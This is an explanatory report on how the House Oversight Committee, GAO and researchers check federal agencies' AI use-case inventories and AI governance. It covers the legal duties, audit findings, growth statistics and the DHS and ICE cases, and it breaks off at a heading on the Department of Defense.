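# House Oversight's scrutiny of federal AI use-case inventories and GAO's AI audits

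## What agencies must report and who checks them

US federal agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) for several thousand tasks, such as searching archives, catching fraud and translating immigration interviews. Under rules that date from December 2020, most agencies must keep a yearly list of these uses, called an AI use-case inventory, and publish most of it. They must also show that they manage the uses properly. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells agencies how to manage AI, sets the format and combines the public lists into a consolidated inventory. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the agencies for Congress, and the House Oversight Committee presses those that fall short. The consolidated inventory for 2025 listed about 3,600 uses from roughly 40 agencies, nearly 70 percent more uses than a year earlier, according to *Disclosed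 government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, from the trade news site FedScoop.

### What counts as a use case

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to carry out its mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. Each entry covers a purpose rather than a piece of software, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how much AI an agency runs. For example, the National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) has one entry for Google's Gemini across its whole office suite and another for a tagging tool at a single museum.

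Congress defined "AI" broadly in the defense authorization law for fiscal year 2019. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains on its page *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) that the definition includes any system that learns from data and improves, as well as any that handles unpredictable circumstances without much human oversight.

Here is one of NARA's entries, lightly condensed, in the four fields of its web page.

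| Field | What NARA reported |
|---|---|
| Name | AI pilot project to screen and flag personally identifiable information in digitized archival records |
| Description | Manual processing is slow and risks exposing private details. The tool would find and redact them, so that the public gets the records sooner. |
| Current status | Pilot, in progress |
| AI techniques | NARA is comparing a custom model on Amazon's cloud with Google Cloud's own service, and will choose after testing both. |

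The 2025 form that agencies submit to OMB has 23 general fields, including the vendor, the start date, the data behind the model and any demographic variables it uses. Nine more fields apply to deployed uses that the agency classifies as high-impact. The agency must stop these uses if they don't meet minimum risk-management practices.

FedScoop reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement changed its entry for a live translation tool from pre-deployment to deployed and added a start date of June 2025, which the previous inventory had lacked. From that one field, readers could work out that the tool had been in use while the public list still had it in development.

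President Trump's stated reason for the AI inventories in 2020 was that the adoption of AI would depend on public trust. Congress later added that they could help agencies find uses they have in common and show companies what the government might buy. The Department of the Interior says on its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Case Inventory* page that tracking uses helps it decide which to prioritize. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit of 23 large civilian agencies, GAO warned that incomplete and inaccurate inventories would hinder the government's management of its own AI.

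### The three sources of the duty

Federal AI inventories began with *Executive Order 13960*, which President Trump signed on December 3, 2020. The order set out nine principles for federal AI, such as lawfulness, accuracy and regular monitoring, and told agencies to list their uses. The Chief Information Officers Council, a body of federal technology chiefs, had 60 days to write instructions, and agencies then had 180 days to produce their first lists. The version of the instructions that GAO later used as its standard is dated October 2021, about eight months after the council's deadline.

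Section 5 of the order also requires each agency, while compiling its inventory, to compare the AI it already operates with the order's principles. Within 120 days of finishing the inventory, the agency must have an approved plan to bring each application into line or retire those that do not conform. The deadline for acting on the plan is much less strict, because agencies "shall strive" to carry it out within 180 days, "subject to existing resource levels." Nobody can sue over a failure, because the order creates no rights that a court could enforce against the government.

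Later the same month, Congress passed the AI in Government Act, which covers guidance rather than inventories. Its text, reprinted from the US Code in CustomsMobile's *Historical and Revision Notes*, gave OMB 270 days to send agencies a memorandum on buying and using AI, removing barriers to its use and guarding against discrimination. The memorandum had to include a template for agency plans. Each agency then had 180 days to post either a plan for following the guidance or a written statement that it neither uses AI nor expects to. The Office of Personnel Management, which runs federal hiring policy, had 18 months to identify the skills AI jobs need, create or update a job category for them, count the people in such jobs and forecast the need two and five years out.

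OMB issued its guidance, memorandum M-24-10, in March 2024, about two and a half years late. Until then, agencies had no guidance to plan around, as GAO noted in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a survey of the AI rules in force at the time.

The Advancing American AI Act, part of the defense authorization law for fiscal year 2023, made the inventory a legal requirement on December 23, 2022. The act requires OMB's director to direct each agency head to prepare an inventory, share it with other agencies and publish it.

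| Source | Duty | Responsible body | Due date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13960, section 5 | List current and planned AI uses | Agencies, except Defense, intelligence agencies and independent regulators | 180 days after the council's instructions, then yearly |
| Executive Order 13960, section 5 | Plan to bring each application into line with the principles or retire it | The same agencies | 120 days after each inventory |
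| AI in Government Act, section 104 | Issue AI guidance with a template for agency plans | OMB | September 23, 2021; updates every two years for ten years |
| AI in Government Act, section 104 | Post a plan to follow the guidance, or a statement of no AI use | All agencies | 180 days after each memorandum (September 30, 2025, for the current one) |
| AI in Government Act, section 105 | Define AI jobs, count them and forecast the need | Office of Personnel Management | June 27, 2022 |
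| Advancing American AI Act, section 7225 | Require agencies to keep, share and publish inventories | OMB | February 21, 2023, then continuously for five years |
| OMB guidance for 2025 | Send the inventory to OMB, then post a public version | Agencies, except Defense and intelligence agencies | December 22, 2025; January 28, 2026 |

The statutory inventory duty expires on February 21, 2028. Congress set it to begin 60 days after enactment, on February 21, 2023, and to run "continuously thereafter for a period of 5 years." (GAO puts the start at February 23, which would move the end by two days.) Unless Congress renews the duty, only Executive Order 13960 and OMB's memorandum will then require agency inventories. Neither sets an end date, but a president can revoke the order and OMB can rewrite the memorandum without a vote in Congress.

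After February 2028, only OMB's memorandum would oblige independent regulators to publish inventories, because Executive Order 13960 never covered them. The Federal Reserve Board's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) page is already based on that memorandum and on the AI in Government Act, which has no inventory clause.

### What survived January 2025

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, gave agencies more than 100 additional AI tasks. President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025. The inventory requirement survived because it was older than the order and had its own basis in statute. The planning requirement in the AI in Government Act survived for the same reason. The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* page, however, names Biden's order as the source of the inventory requirement, in an introduction evidently written for the 2024 list.

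OMB issued M-24-10 under Biden, but revoking his order did not by itself undo what agencies had done under it, according to Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. M-24-10 stayed in place until April 3, 2025, when OMB's director replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21; Vought, 2025). M-25-21 now governs reporting and keeps the yearly inventory and its public version.

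By July 2025, GAO counted 94 governmentwide AI requirements in force, 51 of which apply to agencies generally. Its list includes the yearly inventory under Executive Order 13960 and the yearly check of AI in use against the order's principles. GAO appears to have made one error, listing the agency plans as due every year until 2036 when Vought asked for them every two years.

OMB sets the detailed reporting instructions each year. In June 2025 it circulated them within the government but, unlike in earlier years, did not initially post them publicly. FedScoop obtained a copy for *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. Agencies were to publish their inventories by December 2, but OMB moved the deadline to January 28, 2026, after a 43-day government shutdown.

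### What stays off the public list

Some uses never enter an inventory. Congress exempted the Department of Defense from the inventory section of the 2022 law, and OMB's rules exclude the intelligence agencies and any AI that is part of a national security system. Defense must still tell OMB when it waives a risk-management practice for a high-impact use, and GAO has audited the department's separate AI inventory process.

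Basic and applied research is also exempt, with exceptions that are easy to misjudge. An agency must list a research project if it aims to develop an application for the agency's own use, if the AI already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals, or if the agency has approved moving it into operations. NASA's list grew more than twentyfold, from 18 uses in 2024 to 425 in 2025. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much and that NASA had begun to include research projects it used to leave out.

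Agencies report other uses to OMB but do not publish them. An agency may withhold an entry when publishing it would conflict with law or governmentwide policy, for example when a Freedom of Information Act exemption applies. If only some details are sensitive, it must publish the rest. OMB does not allow an agency to withhold a use because the public never deals with it directly, or to hide inefficiency or lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment. However, each agency decides for itself what to withhold, and the 2025 guidance does not require it to publish how many uses it withheld. FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that the Department of Justice acknowledged withholding some information from its 2025 inventory, but outsiders cannot tell from such a general notice how much is missing.

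Agencies report everyday office software in less detail. Executive Order 13960 exempted AI inside common products such as word processors. OMB now interprets the law as not letting agencies omit commercial AI entirely, so they report it on a separate form covering 20 common uses, from drafting documents and writing code to unlocking a phone by face. They must still report any high-impact use individually. A small agency may have only commercial products to report. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists nothing else; for sorting email, it lists Microsoft 365 Copilot, with 1 to 100 users.

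### Who does the checking

OMB has the most direct power over the lists. It decides which fields agencies fill in and when, and it reviews what they send, but it leaves the important judgments to the agencies. An agency's chief AI officer oversees the decision on whether a use is high-impact. If the agency decides that a presumptively high-impact use is not high-impact, OMB sees the written reasoning only if it asks. The 2025 guidance has no penalty for a late inventory, and EPA first posted its list on February 10, 2026, thirteen days after the deadline. OMB also cannot cancel the statutory duty before it lapses. Because OMB is part of the Executive Office of the President, it has to both promote AI and police the reporting when an administration wants faster adoption.

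Each large agency's inspector general can also audit its use of AI. The Small Business Administration's inspector general found that the agency needed an AI governance board and needed to classify its high-impact AI uses better, FedScoop reported in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

GAO works for Congress, outside the executive branch. It can start a review on its own authority, compare an agency's inventory with the rules, publish the errors and recommend fixes, but it cannot force anyone to act on its findings. When GAO issued 35 recommendations in December 2023, OMB rejected one of those addressed to it. For the 2025 survey, OMB officials declined to meet GAO's auditors, and OMB did not respond to a request for comments on the draft. GAO still published the report, working from the laws and memoranda, and addressed it to the leaders of two House committees, including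 the Oversight Committee's chairman, James Comer, and its senior Democrat, Robert Garcia.

Unlike GAO, the committee can respond to such a report by calling officials to a hearing, demanding answers by letter, subpoenaing documents and drafting legislation. It has drafted a bill to replace the laws described here. Members of the minority party can write their own letters, but they need votes from the majority to issue a subpoena. The committee has no authority to correct an inventory entry or switch off a system, and it does not set agency budgets, which is the job of the appropriations committees. To change what agencies must report, it needs both chambers of Congress to pass a bill, and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

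## Checking whether an inventory is complete and accurate

An inventory can contain incomplete or mistaken entries, which an auditor can find by comparing them with the instructions. It can also omit a use, which only someone who knows about that use from another source will notice. Researchers at Stanford University looked for missing inventories and missing uses in 2022, and GAO published an audit of the entries in 2023.

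### The search for missing lists

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) published the white paper *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* on December 20, 2022, and members of the Oversight Committee later used it to press agencies. The conference version, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023), describes the method in full.

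The researchers started from a directory of 278 federal agencies and bureaus and removed those exempt from Executive Order 13960. For each of the remaining 220, they looked for an inventory at its designated web address, through a general web search, through a search of the agency's own site, and in the AI.gov document library. They searched in October and November 2022, and agencies should have published their inventories by March of that year.

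The researchers found no inventory for 168 of the 220 agencies (76 percent), either separately or within the parent department's. That figure probably overstates noncompliance, because some of these agencies may have had no AI to report, and the rules did not say whether they had to say so. The researchers got a better measure by narrowing the group to 49 agencies and bureaus where an earlier survey, for a federal body that studies agency procedure, had already identified AI uses. Of these, 23 (47 percent) had published no inventory.

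Some agencies that published inventories left out AI uses that were already public. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory did not list the Traveler Verification Service, which Customs and Border Protection uses to match travelers' faces to photographs. Customs and Border Protection had a public website about the technology and had published six privacy assessments of its border biometrics. The Department of Energy listed 45 uses, all from three of its offices, although its fossil energy office had advertised more than 60 AI projects in 2020. Some of those projects may have been exempt research, but Lawrence and colleagues still thought 45 was implausible as a full count and suspected that the other offices had never responded.

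The researchers also tracked 45 requirements in the AI in Government Act and two executive orders. Their headline finding, that they could verify fewer than 40 percent as implemented, is easy to misread as saying that agencies ignored the rest. They confirmed 11, found seven that the government had missed, and could not settle 26 from public documents. (Those numbers add up to 44, and the summary table appears to have its "implemented" and "not implemented" columns swapped.)

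After the white paper came out, at least eight agencies posted an inventory or an explanation, including the Treasury, the Department of Transportation and the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs federal buildings and purchasing. Lawrence and colleagues did not claim to have caused these postings.

### GAO's audit of the entries

Unlike the Stanford team, GAO's auditors could see the inventories that agencies had sent to OMB as well as the public versions. Their audit (GAO-24-105980), released on December 12, 2023, covered the fiscal year 2022 inventories of 23 large civilian agencies, which are the agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act of 1990 except the Department of Defense.

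GAO began with the October 2021 reporting template, which had five required parts: the name of the use and the office responsible, a contact, a short summary, the life-cycle stage, and whether to withhold the entry from the public. The auditors compared each entry with these requirements, ran electronic tests for obvious errors, looked for duplicates and entries that did not belong, and got written answers from agency officials.

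Twenty agencies reported 1,241 uses. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), the Small Business Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported none. Agencies described 228 of the uses as in operation and 516 as planned. For the other 497, or 40 percent, they left the stage blank or gave an answer that was not on the template, so the number in operation could have been well above 228. Planned uses were a majority only among entries with a usable answer, although GAO's summary describes most of the uses as planned.

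The count of undisclosed uses also calls for caution. GAO classed 888 uses as public and 353 as sensitive or undisclosed, but the second group includes every use for which the agency skipped the question. All 117 of the Department of Energy's uses are in that group, even though GAO says elsewhere that the department published its inventory.

Fifteen of the 20 inventories had gaps or errors.

| Fault | Agencies | Extent or example |
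|---|---|---|
| Required information missing | 13 | Across all the inventories, 346 entries had no life-cycle stage |
| Life-cycle stage not on the template | 9 | 151 entries; the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) wrote "FDA approved" |
| Research that the rules excluded | 9 | 277 entries |
| Duplicate names | 4 | Eight entries matched in both name and summary |
| Not AI | 2 | The State Department later removed 15 entries |

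Officials blamed staff mistakes and different interpretations of the instructions. The State Department had listed research projects because it expected them to go into use eventually. VA complained that none of the permitted stages fit its systems and that the template had no "other" option.

The five agencies with comprehensive information were the Departments of Education and Justice, the National Science Foundation, the Social Security Administration and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). Together they had reported 19 uses, about 1.5 percent of the total. An agency with four entries can fill in every field much more easily than NASA, which had 390.

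GAO also used "comprehensive" to mean only that an agency had completed the fields for the uses it chose to list. The Stanford team had searched for unlisted uses, but GAO did not. The Department of Justice's inventory met GAO's standard with four entries in 2022, and by 2025 it listed 314. Much of that growth may be new AI, but GAO's method could not have shown whether four was the correct count in 2022.

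### Who met the wider requirements

GAO also tested the 23 agencies against other AI requirements. It checked whether each agency had prepared an inventory, published it, named a responsible AI official, and made a plan to bring its AI into line with Executive Order 13960 or retire it. Agencies with power to regulate AI also had to give OMB a plan for using that power. GAO could not test a sixth requirement, a plan for following OMB's guidance on buying and using AI, because OMB had not yet issued the guidance.

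Ten agencies met every requirement that applied to them, 12 met some, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was exempt as an independent regulator. Agencies had the most trouble with the plan to fix or retire nonconforming AI. Eight agencies had no plan, and EPA and NASA had incomplete ones. Commerce and Interior had decided that their uses already conformed.

For this test, GAO counted an inventory regardless of its quality. Five of the ten successful agencies (Energy, Labor, State, VA and the US Agency for International Development) were among the 15 with faulty inventories. Another two, HUD and the Small Business Administration, had reported no AI. Justice, the National Science Foundation and the Social Security Administration were the only agencies that reported AI and did well on both tests.

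The Stanford work casts doubt on HUD's clean result. Lawrence and colleagues counted HUD as noncompliant in their narrowest group because the earlier survey had identified AI there. HUD may have dropped whatever the survey found, or may never have gone beyond considering it. But an agency that wrongly reports no AI would pass GAO's test.

Three offices with governmentwide duties also fell short:

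- OMB had still not issued its overdue guidance on AI.
- OPM had finished only the first of its four workforce tasks, identifying the skills that AI jobs need.
- The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy said it had designated 14 of the agencies to carry out an earlier order on AI, which included planning for regulation, but it had not told them so. Two agencies told GAO that they did not know whether they were on the list.

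### The 35 recommendations

GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Fifteen were for an agency to correct its inventory, ten were to produce or finish a plan for bringing its AI into line with the 2020 order, and four were to plan for regulating AI. The other six concerned the governmentwide duties of OMB, OPM and the science office. Ten agencies agreed, three agreed in part and four took no position.

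OMB and the White House science office each rejected one GAO recommendation. GAO had asked OMB to publish a schedule for its coming AI policies, and OMB replied that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 already contained one. This disagreement was mostly about timing, because Biden had signed the order after GAO sent out its draft. GAO accepted that the order satisfied the recommendation.

The science office raised a more fundamental objection. It argued that the designated agencies were the members of a White House committee on AI, that it had told the members who was on it, and that nothing in the earlier order required it to notify anyone. GAO conceded the last point. But the order defines the designated agencies by the work they do, as determined by the committee's leaders, and officials had told the auditors that they had no record of any notification. GAO kept the recommendation,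 which was reasonable because an agency is unlikely to carry out a duty it doesn't know it has.

VA agreed with GAO's recommendation but disputed the findings behind it. VA defended its research entries, and GAO removed its criticism of them from the final report. The executive order excludes research, but the instructions allowed it in some cases, such as when an agency planned to put the results into operation. GAO kept its criticism of the entry "FDA approved" because the template told agencies to choose from the list and gave them a separate column for comments.

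By August 2024, GAO had closed four of the 35 recommendations as implemented. Two dealt with OPM's work on job rotations for AI staff, one with the Department of Transportation's plan for regulating AI, and one with the OMB schedule. GAO based the last closure entirely on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump has since revoked.

In August 2024, GAO still listed all 15 of its inventory recommendations as open. Homeland Security and VA had each submitted a newer inventory, but GAO found information missing from both. Transportation had used an earlier year's instructions to fill in its inventory. EPA reported that it had updated its inventory but did not provide a copy. Energy had promised a corrected inventory by March 1, 2024, but moved the date to the end of that year.

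However, those updates came before agencies compiled their 2024 and 2025 inventories under more detailed instructions. "Open" means GAO has not confirmed the fix, so some agencies may have made it since.

### How fast did reported AI use grow?

The 2025 consolidated inventory has 3,611 entries, but a total reveals little when the reporting keeps changing. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* puts the growth over 2024 at 105 percent, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69 percent.

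Both percentages are calculated correctly, but from different 2024 totals. Government Executive started from 1,757 uses. The 69 percent figure starts from 2,133, the total that FedScoop says the 2024 inventory "ultimately" reached. A reposted news article, *Federal AI use cases double in 2024, new report shows*, attributes the lower total to 37 agencies, compared with 41 for the higher one. Late submissions probably account for the 376 additional uses. If so, 69 percent is the fairer figure, because it compares two fuller lists.

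| Inventory | Uses | Agencies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2022 | 1,241 (888 public) | 20 | GAO |
| 2023 | About 700 | 21 | FedScoop, Brookings |
| 2024, lower total | 1,757 | 37 | Government Executive, reposted article |
| 2024, higher total | 2,133 | 41 | FedScoop |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 41 | Government Executive, Brookings |

Government Executive counts 56 submitting agencies for 2025 rather than 41. Its count may include agencies that sent OMB only the separate form for commercial products, or that had nothing to list.

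Even the 69 percent growth from the larger base is inflated by a change at NASA. The agency added 407 entries, mainly because it changed how it reports research, and these make up more than a quarter of the governmentwide increase. Excluding NASA from both years lowers the growth to about 51 percent.

NASA listed 390 AI uses for fiscal year 2022, in an inventory that GAO faulted for including research, then 18 in 2024 and 425 in 2025. These changes are much more likely to reflect different readings of the research exemption than NASA giving up 95 percent of its AI and then getting it all back.

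The same thing may have happened on a smaller scale at the Department of Energy, whose list more than quadrupled in 2025, to 340 uses. FedScoop reported that the department credited a clearer definition of research when its list grew in 2023, and that the total fell the next year. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings said the governmentwide rise probably came from both better reporting and new AI, and also from NASA.

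The total also doesn't measure how much AI is running. About 9 percent of the 2025 entries are for uses that agencies have retired. Brookings found that, among uses with a reported stage, nearly 60 percent were in a pilot or had not yet reached one. But OMB lets an agency report some widely used applications once even if many offices have them, and the inventory omits any AI that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, brought into agencies.

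Blank fields can also mislead. The CIO Council's *AI in Action*, an official summary of the 2024 inventory, reported that agencies had developed about half of their uses in-house. For 2025, Brookings found contractors involved in about 63 percent of the roughly 1,600 entries with any information on who built the system. More than half of the 2025 list has no such information, so the difference between the two years may not reflect a shift toward outside suppliers.

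The shutdown further complicated the comparison. The original deadline for sending 2025 inventories to OMB, November 4, fell during the shutdown, and the eight-week extension for publication gave agencies more time to add uses. Several agencies then changed their entries in April 2026, around a deadline for managing high-impact uses, so an agency's January list may not match the consolidated one.

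OMB initially chose not to publish the 2025 instructions, which made it harder for outsiders to check the inventories. GAO's audit had relied on a template to check each entry. OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) had come with a data dictionary for the fields.

A permanent tracking number for each use would solve part of the problem, because readers could follow a system from year to year even if the agency renamed it. The instructions have required these numbers since 2023, but some agencies still don't maintain them, and OMB left them out of its consolidated lists for 2023 and 2024. Brookings had to match entries by agency and name, which worked for just over 1,000 uses, about half of the 2024 list. The others may have ended, or they may be in the 2025 inventory under new names.

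## Checking whether the listed systems are properly governed

An agency can describe an AI system accurately in its inventory even if the system does harm. GAO gives the example of a US health care model that scored patients to identify those who needed extra help with complex illnesses. Researchers found that Black patients were at higher risk of bad outcomes than white patients with the same score. The developers had used spending on care as a stand-in for medical need, and Black patients tend to spend less for the same level of need. An inventory entry could have listed the model's purpose, vendor and start date correctly without showing this problem. Even the field for demographic variables would not have shown it, because the model did not use race.

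To find a fault like that, someone has to examine the data and the test results. GAO published a guide to doing so, the AI Accountability Framework, in June 2021.

### GAO's framework for auditing AI

GAO spent 16 months developing the framework. It held a two-day forum in September 2020 with experts from government, industry, universities and nonprofits, reviewed the literature, and interviewed auditors, developers and civil liberties advocates. GAO called a practice "key" if at least two independent sources described it as important for putting an AI system into use. That is a fairly low threshold, and agreement among experts does not prove that the practices make AI safer.

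The framework has 31 key practices in four parts.

| Part | What the practices cover | Example of a question | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance (9) | Goals, roles, values, workforce, stakeholders, risk management, specifications, legal compliance, transparency | How much risk will the agency tolerate from this system? | Risk management plans; interviews with managers, lawyers and vendors |
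| Data (8) | Sources, reliability, categories, choice of variables, synthetic data, links between data streams, bias, security and privacy | Do the data represent the people the system serves? | Samples of the training data, which the auditor analyzes statistically |
| Performance (9) | Documentation, metrics and assessment, for each component and again for the whole system; suitability of outputs; bias; human supervision | What did the tests find, and what did the agency correct? | Test results and records of changes |
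| Monitoring (5) | Planning, drift in the data or model, records of corrections, continued usefulness, conditions for wider use | How often does the agency check the system? | Monitoring plans and schedules |

For each practice, the auditor collects and reviews documents and interviews the people involved. The interviews matter because an agency can have a good written plan that nobody follows.

The framework is audit guidance, not a legal requirement, although Congress has considered requiring agencies to write governance charters for some AI systems. GAO told a House committee in January 2024 that it follows the framework for its own AI projects and that the New York State auditor's office has also implemented it. When GAO audits an agency against the framework, it can strengthen its case by citing rules the agency must follow or promises the agency has made.

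### Homeland Security's AI for cybersecurity

In February 2024, GAO published an audit of how the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) managed its AI for cybersecurity. Candice Wright, one of the GAO directors responsible, told Federal News Network that the audit was GAO's first attempt to apply the framework.

The auditors started from the department's 2022 inventory, which listed 21 uses, two of them for cybersecurity. Both were parts of a system that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a DHS agency, runs to share information about cyber threats with companies and other governments.

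One of the two, Automated Scoring and Feedback, rates how much confidence to place in a threat report. After a series of interviews, CISA staff told the auditors that the tool was not AI. The department's technology office had listed it because it met the broad legal definition. GAO concluded that the department's inventory of AI for cybersecurity was "not accurate." That seems harsh when the tool's status is disputed and GAO itself describes it as a predictive model.

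GAO's criticism of the review process is better founded. The technology office had cut 79 candidate uses to 21, but relied on the offices that submitted them to decide whether each was AI. In November 2023, four months after CISA staff said the scoring tool was not AI, DHS still listed it publicly.

That left Automated PII Detection, which scans incoming threat reports for personally identifiable information (PII), such as names and email addresses, and flags it so that an analyst can remove any that is unrelated to the threat. From the framework's 31 practices, GAO chose 11 that suited this tool and an early stage of AI adoption. It rated each on a five-step scale, according to how many of the framework's questions CISA could answer with evidence.

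| Practice | Implemented | What GAO found |
|---|---|---|
| Clear goals | Mostly | CISA measured accuracy but not speed, although speed was one of its goals |
| Roles and responsibilities | Partially | CISA had defined general project roles but none specific to the tool |
| Stakeholder involvement | Fully | CISA had consulted other agencies, companies and civil liberties groups |
| Technical specifications | Fully | CISA had documented them and explained how they served the tool's goals |
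| Legal compliance | Fully | DHS had carried out privacy reviews and a privacy impact assessment |
| Data sources | Not at all | CISA had no record of where the development data came from |
| Data reliability | Not at all | Officials knew of no assessment but considered the data adequate |
| Documentation of components | Mostly | CISA had compared several products but could not show how it tuned the one it chose |
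| Documentation of the whole system | Minimally | CISA had not documented how it tested the tool before deployment |
| Human supervision | Fully | CISA had written procedures for the analysts who review flagged reports |
| Monitoring plan | Partially | The plan covered the larger system but not this tool |

CISA therefore met four practices fully, five to some degree and two not at all.

Under the framework's data-sources practice, an auditor asks how the agency has documented the origins of its data, including any labels and alterations. To answer this, the auditor collects the data management plans and provenance records, checks whether they clearly identify the sources, and interviews the people who handled the data.

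CISA had no such records. Officials told the auditors that the data "may have" included made-up names, email addresses and Social Security numbers. The people who had built the tool were no longer available, and CISA keeps records for only three years. GAO rated the practice "not implemented" and recommended that CISA document the sources. DHS agreed, though it's unclear how CISA could do that if the data are gone. CISA may have to reconstruct what it can, or redevelop the tool with data it can trace.

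A senior DHS official objected to the criticism of CISA's documentation. The official said that the department had followed its existing acquisition process, which did not require so much detail, and that CISA had built the tool before there was federal guidance on AI. GAO replied that CISA had updated the tool as recently as May 2022, and that the department's own 2020 AI strategy called for continual performance checks. The reply is persuasive for the later changes, but less so for the tool's original development, which began in 2015.

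GAO worked from documents and interviews, so its ratings cover how well CISA managed the tool, not how much personal information the tool missed. GAO gave human supervision its top rating, for example, but analysts review a report only when the tool finds more than one type of personal information in a single field. CISA had narrowed the rule because its staff could not keep up with the volume. A report whose only personal information is an email address could therefore go out without a human check.

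GAO made eight recommendations, seven on the tool and one on checking inventory submissions. DHS agreed with all of them. GAO's web page for the audit lists all eight as open.

### Homeland Security's 2026 inventory

By early 2026 the department was using far more AI, and much of it had greater consequences for individuals than a privacy filter. Its January 2026 inventory listed more than 200 active uses, almost 37 percent more than in July 2025, according to FedScoop. Law enforcement was the most common purpose, Nextgov reported in *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

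GAO reviewed this inventory in February 2026 and found that it contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). That would be a clear improvement, since GAO had found gaps in the department's 2022 and 2023 inventories. But GAO's finding that DHS supplied the information does not establish that the systems work.

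Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used the Mobile Fortify app since May 2025 to identify people from their faces, fingerprints or identity documents. The app sends the images to matching systems run by Customs and Border Protection, and ICE states in its inventory entry that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the models. ICE answered the form's question about monitoring for harm to privacy and civil rights with "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established." EconoTimes found no monitoring results or performance rate in the entry.

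That answer fills the field. An auditor using GAO's framework would ask to see the protocols and find out how often ICE applied them.

Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026), published by the legal site Just Security, that the public still cannot assess the risks and effects of particular systems. This is compatible with GAO's finding, because agencies can give every required answer without giving useful information. They also accuse DHS and ICE of failing to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. That is harder to reconcile with GAO's finding, unless an answer like ICE's counts as complete but falls short of what the standards were meant to achieve.

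The department's reporting problems began before the current administration. Lawfare reported that, according to records released in a lawsuit, ICE had about 42 AI tools in May 2024, under President Biden, when the public inventory listed 23. Agencies may withhold some uses, so the gap does not by itself prove a violation. But EconoTimes reported that the inspector general found 66 uses on the department's internal list that the department had left out of public reporting without a formal justification. The inspector general also identified 20 areas of AI governance that needed work but praised steps such as the appointment of a chief AI officer, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025).

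### Which uses count as high-impact

OMB's memorandum M-25-21 requires safeguards only for high-impact uses of AI. According to EconoTimes, a use is high-impact when an agency relies on the AI's output as a "principal basis" for decisions or actions that bind people legally or significantly affect their rights or safety. A face match that leads officers to detain someone would probably qualify, but a program that schedules the officers' shifts probably would not.

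Before deploying a high-impact use, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. It must then monitor the system, train the people who operate it, keep it under human oversight, give people a way to appeal, and seek feedback from users and the public. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, a year after the memorandum, to put these practices in place for systems already in use.

M-25-21 still requires agencies to plan for harmful effects, but it drops the Biden-era memorandum's explicit requirement to assess whether a system performs worse for some demographic groups, EconoTimes noted. This matters for tools like Mobile Fortify. GAO's framework suggests testing accuracy separately for each group, and cites government tests in which facial recognition generally performed better on lighter-skinned men than on darker-skinned women. Those tests are several years old, and current systems may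 do better, but an agency would have to test its own system to find out.

FedScoop reported that DHS updated its inventory months after the deadline to show its practices for high-impact uses. DHS may have adopted the practices on time and published them late, but outsiders could not tell until the update.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. In October 2026, DHS gave its own officer broader discretion through a new AI directive, which lets the officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including those on prohibited uses (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). An internal directive cannot loosen OMB's conditions, so the change probably matters most for prohibitions that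 DHS adopted itself.

### Is the test too narrow?

The 2025 consolidated inventory has 445 high-impact uses, about 12 percent of the total. Agencies considered another 110 uses that OMB's rules presume to be high-impact and decided they were not, which is about one for every four uses they accepted as high-impact.

Critics object that "principal basis" leaves out AI that strongly influences a decision without formally making it. ICE's Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting tool (ELITE), for example, extracts people's addresses from records such as warrants and rap sheets. DHS ruled the tool was not high-impact and says officers review and validate each lead before deciding what to do, according to EconoTimes. But if the tool picks out the wrong address and a hurried officer accepts it, agents could go to the wrong home.

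In GAO's framework, human review is a safeguard for the auditor to test. Under M-25-21, however, the same review can help justify exempting the system from mandatory safeguards, including the requirement to monitor it.

The main argument for a narrow test is that testing, impact assessments and appeals take staff time. A test that covered any AI with some influence on a decision could extend these requirements to search tools, translators and document sorters. Agencies might respond by filling in forms mechanically or giving up useful tools, while the riskiest systems got less attention. The narrow wording predates the Trump administration, since the Biden-era memorandum also used "principal basis".

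A narrow test is defensible if agencies apply it honestly, but outsiders can't easily check whether they do. If officers reject many of the bad addresses ELITE suggests, their review is a real check, but if they accept nearly everything, the tool is making the decision in practice and DHS should treat it as high-impact. Publishing ELITE's rejection rate and the written reasoning for all 110 exclusions would do more to settle the argument than rewording the test.

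### The Department of Defense

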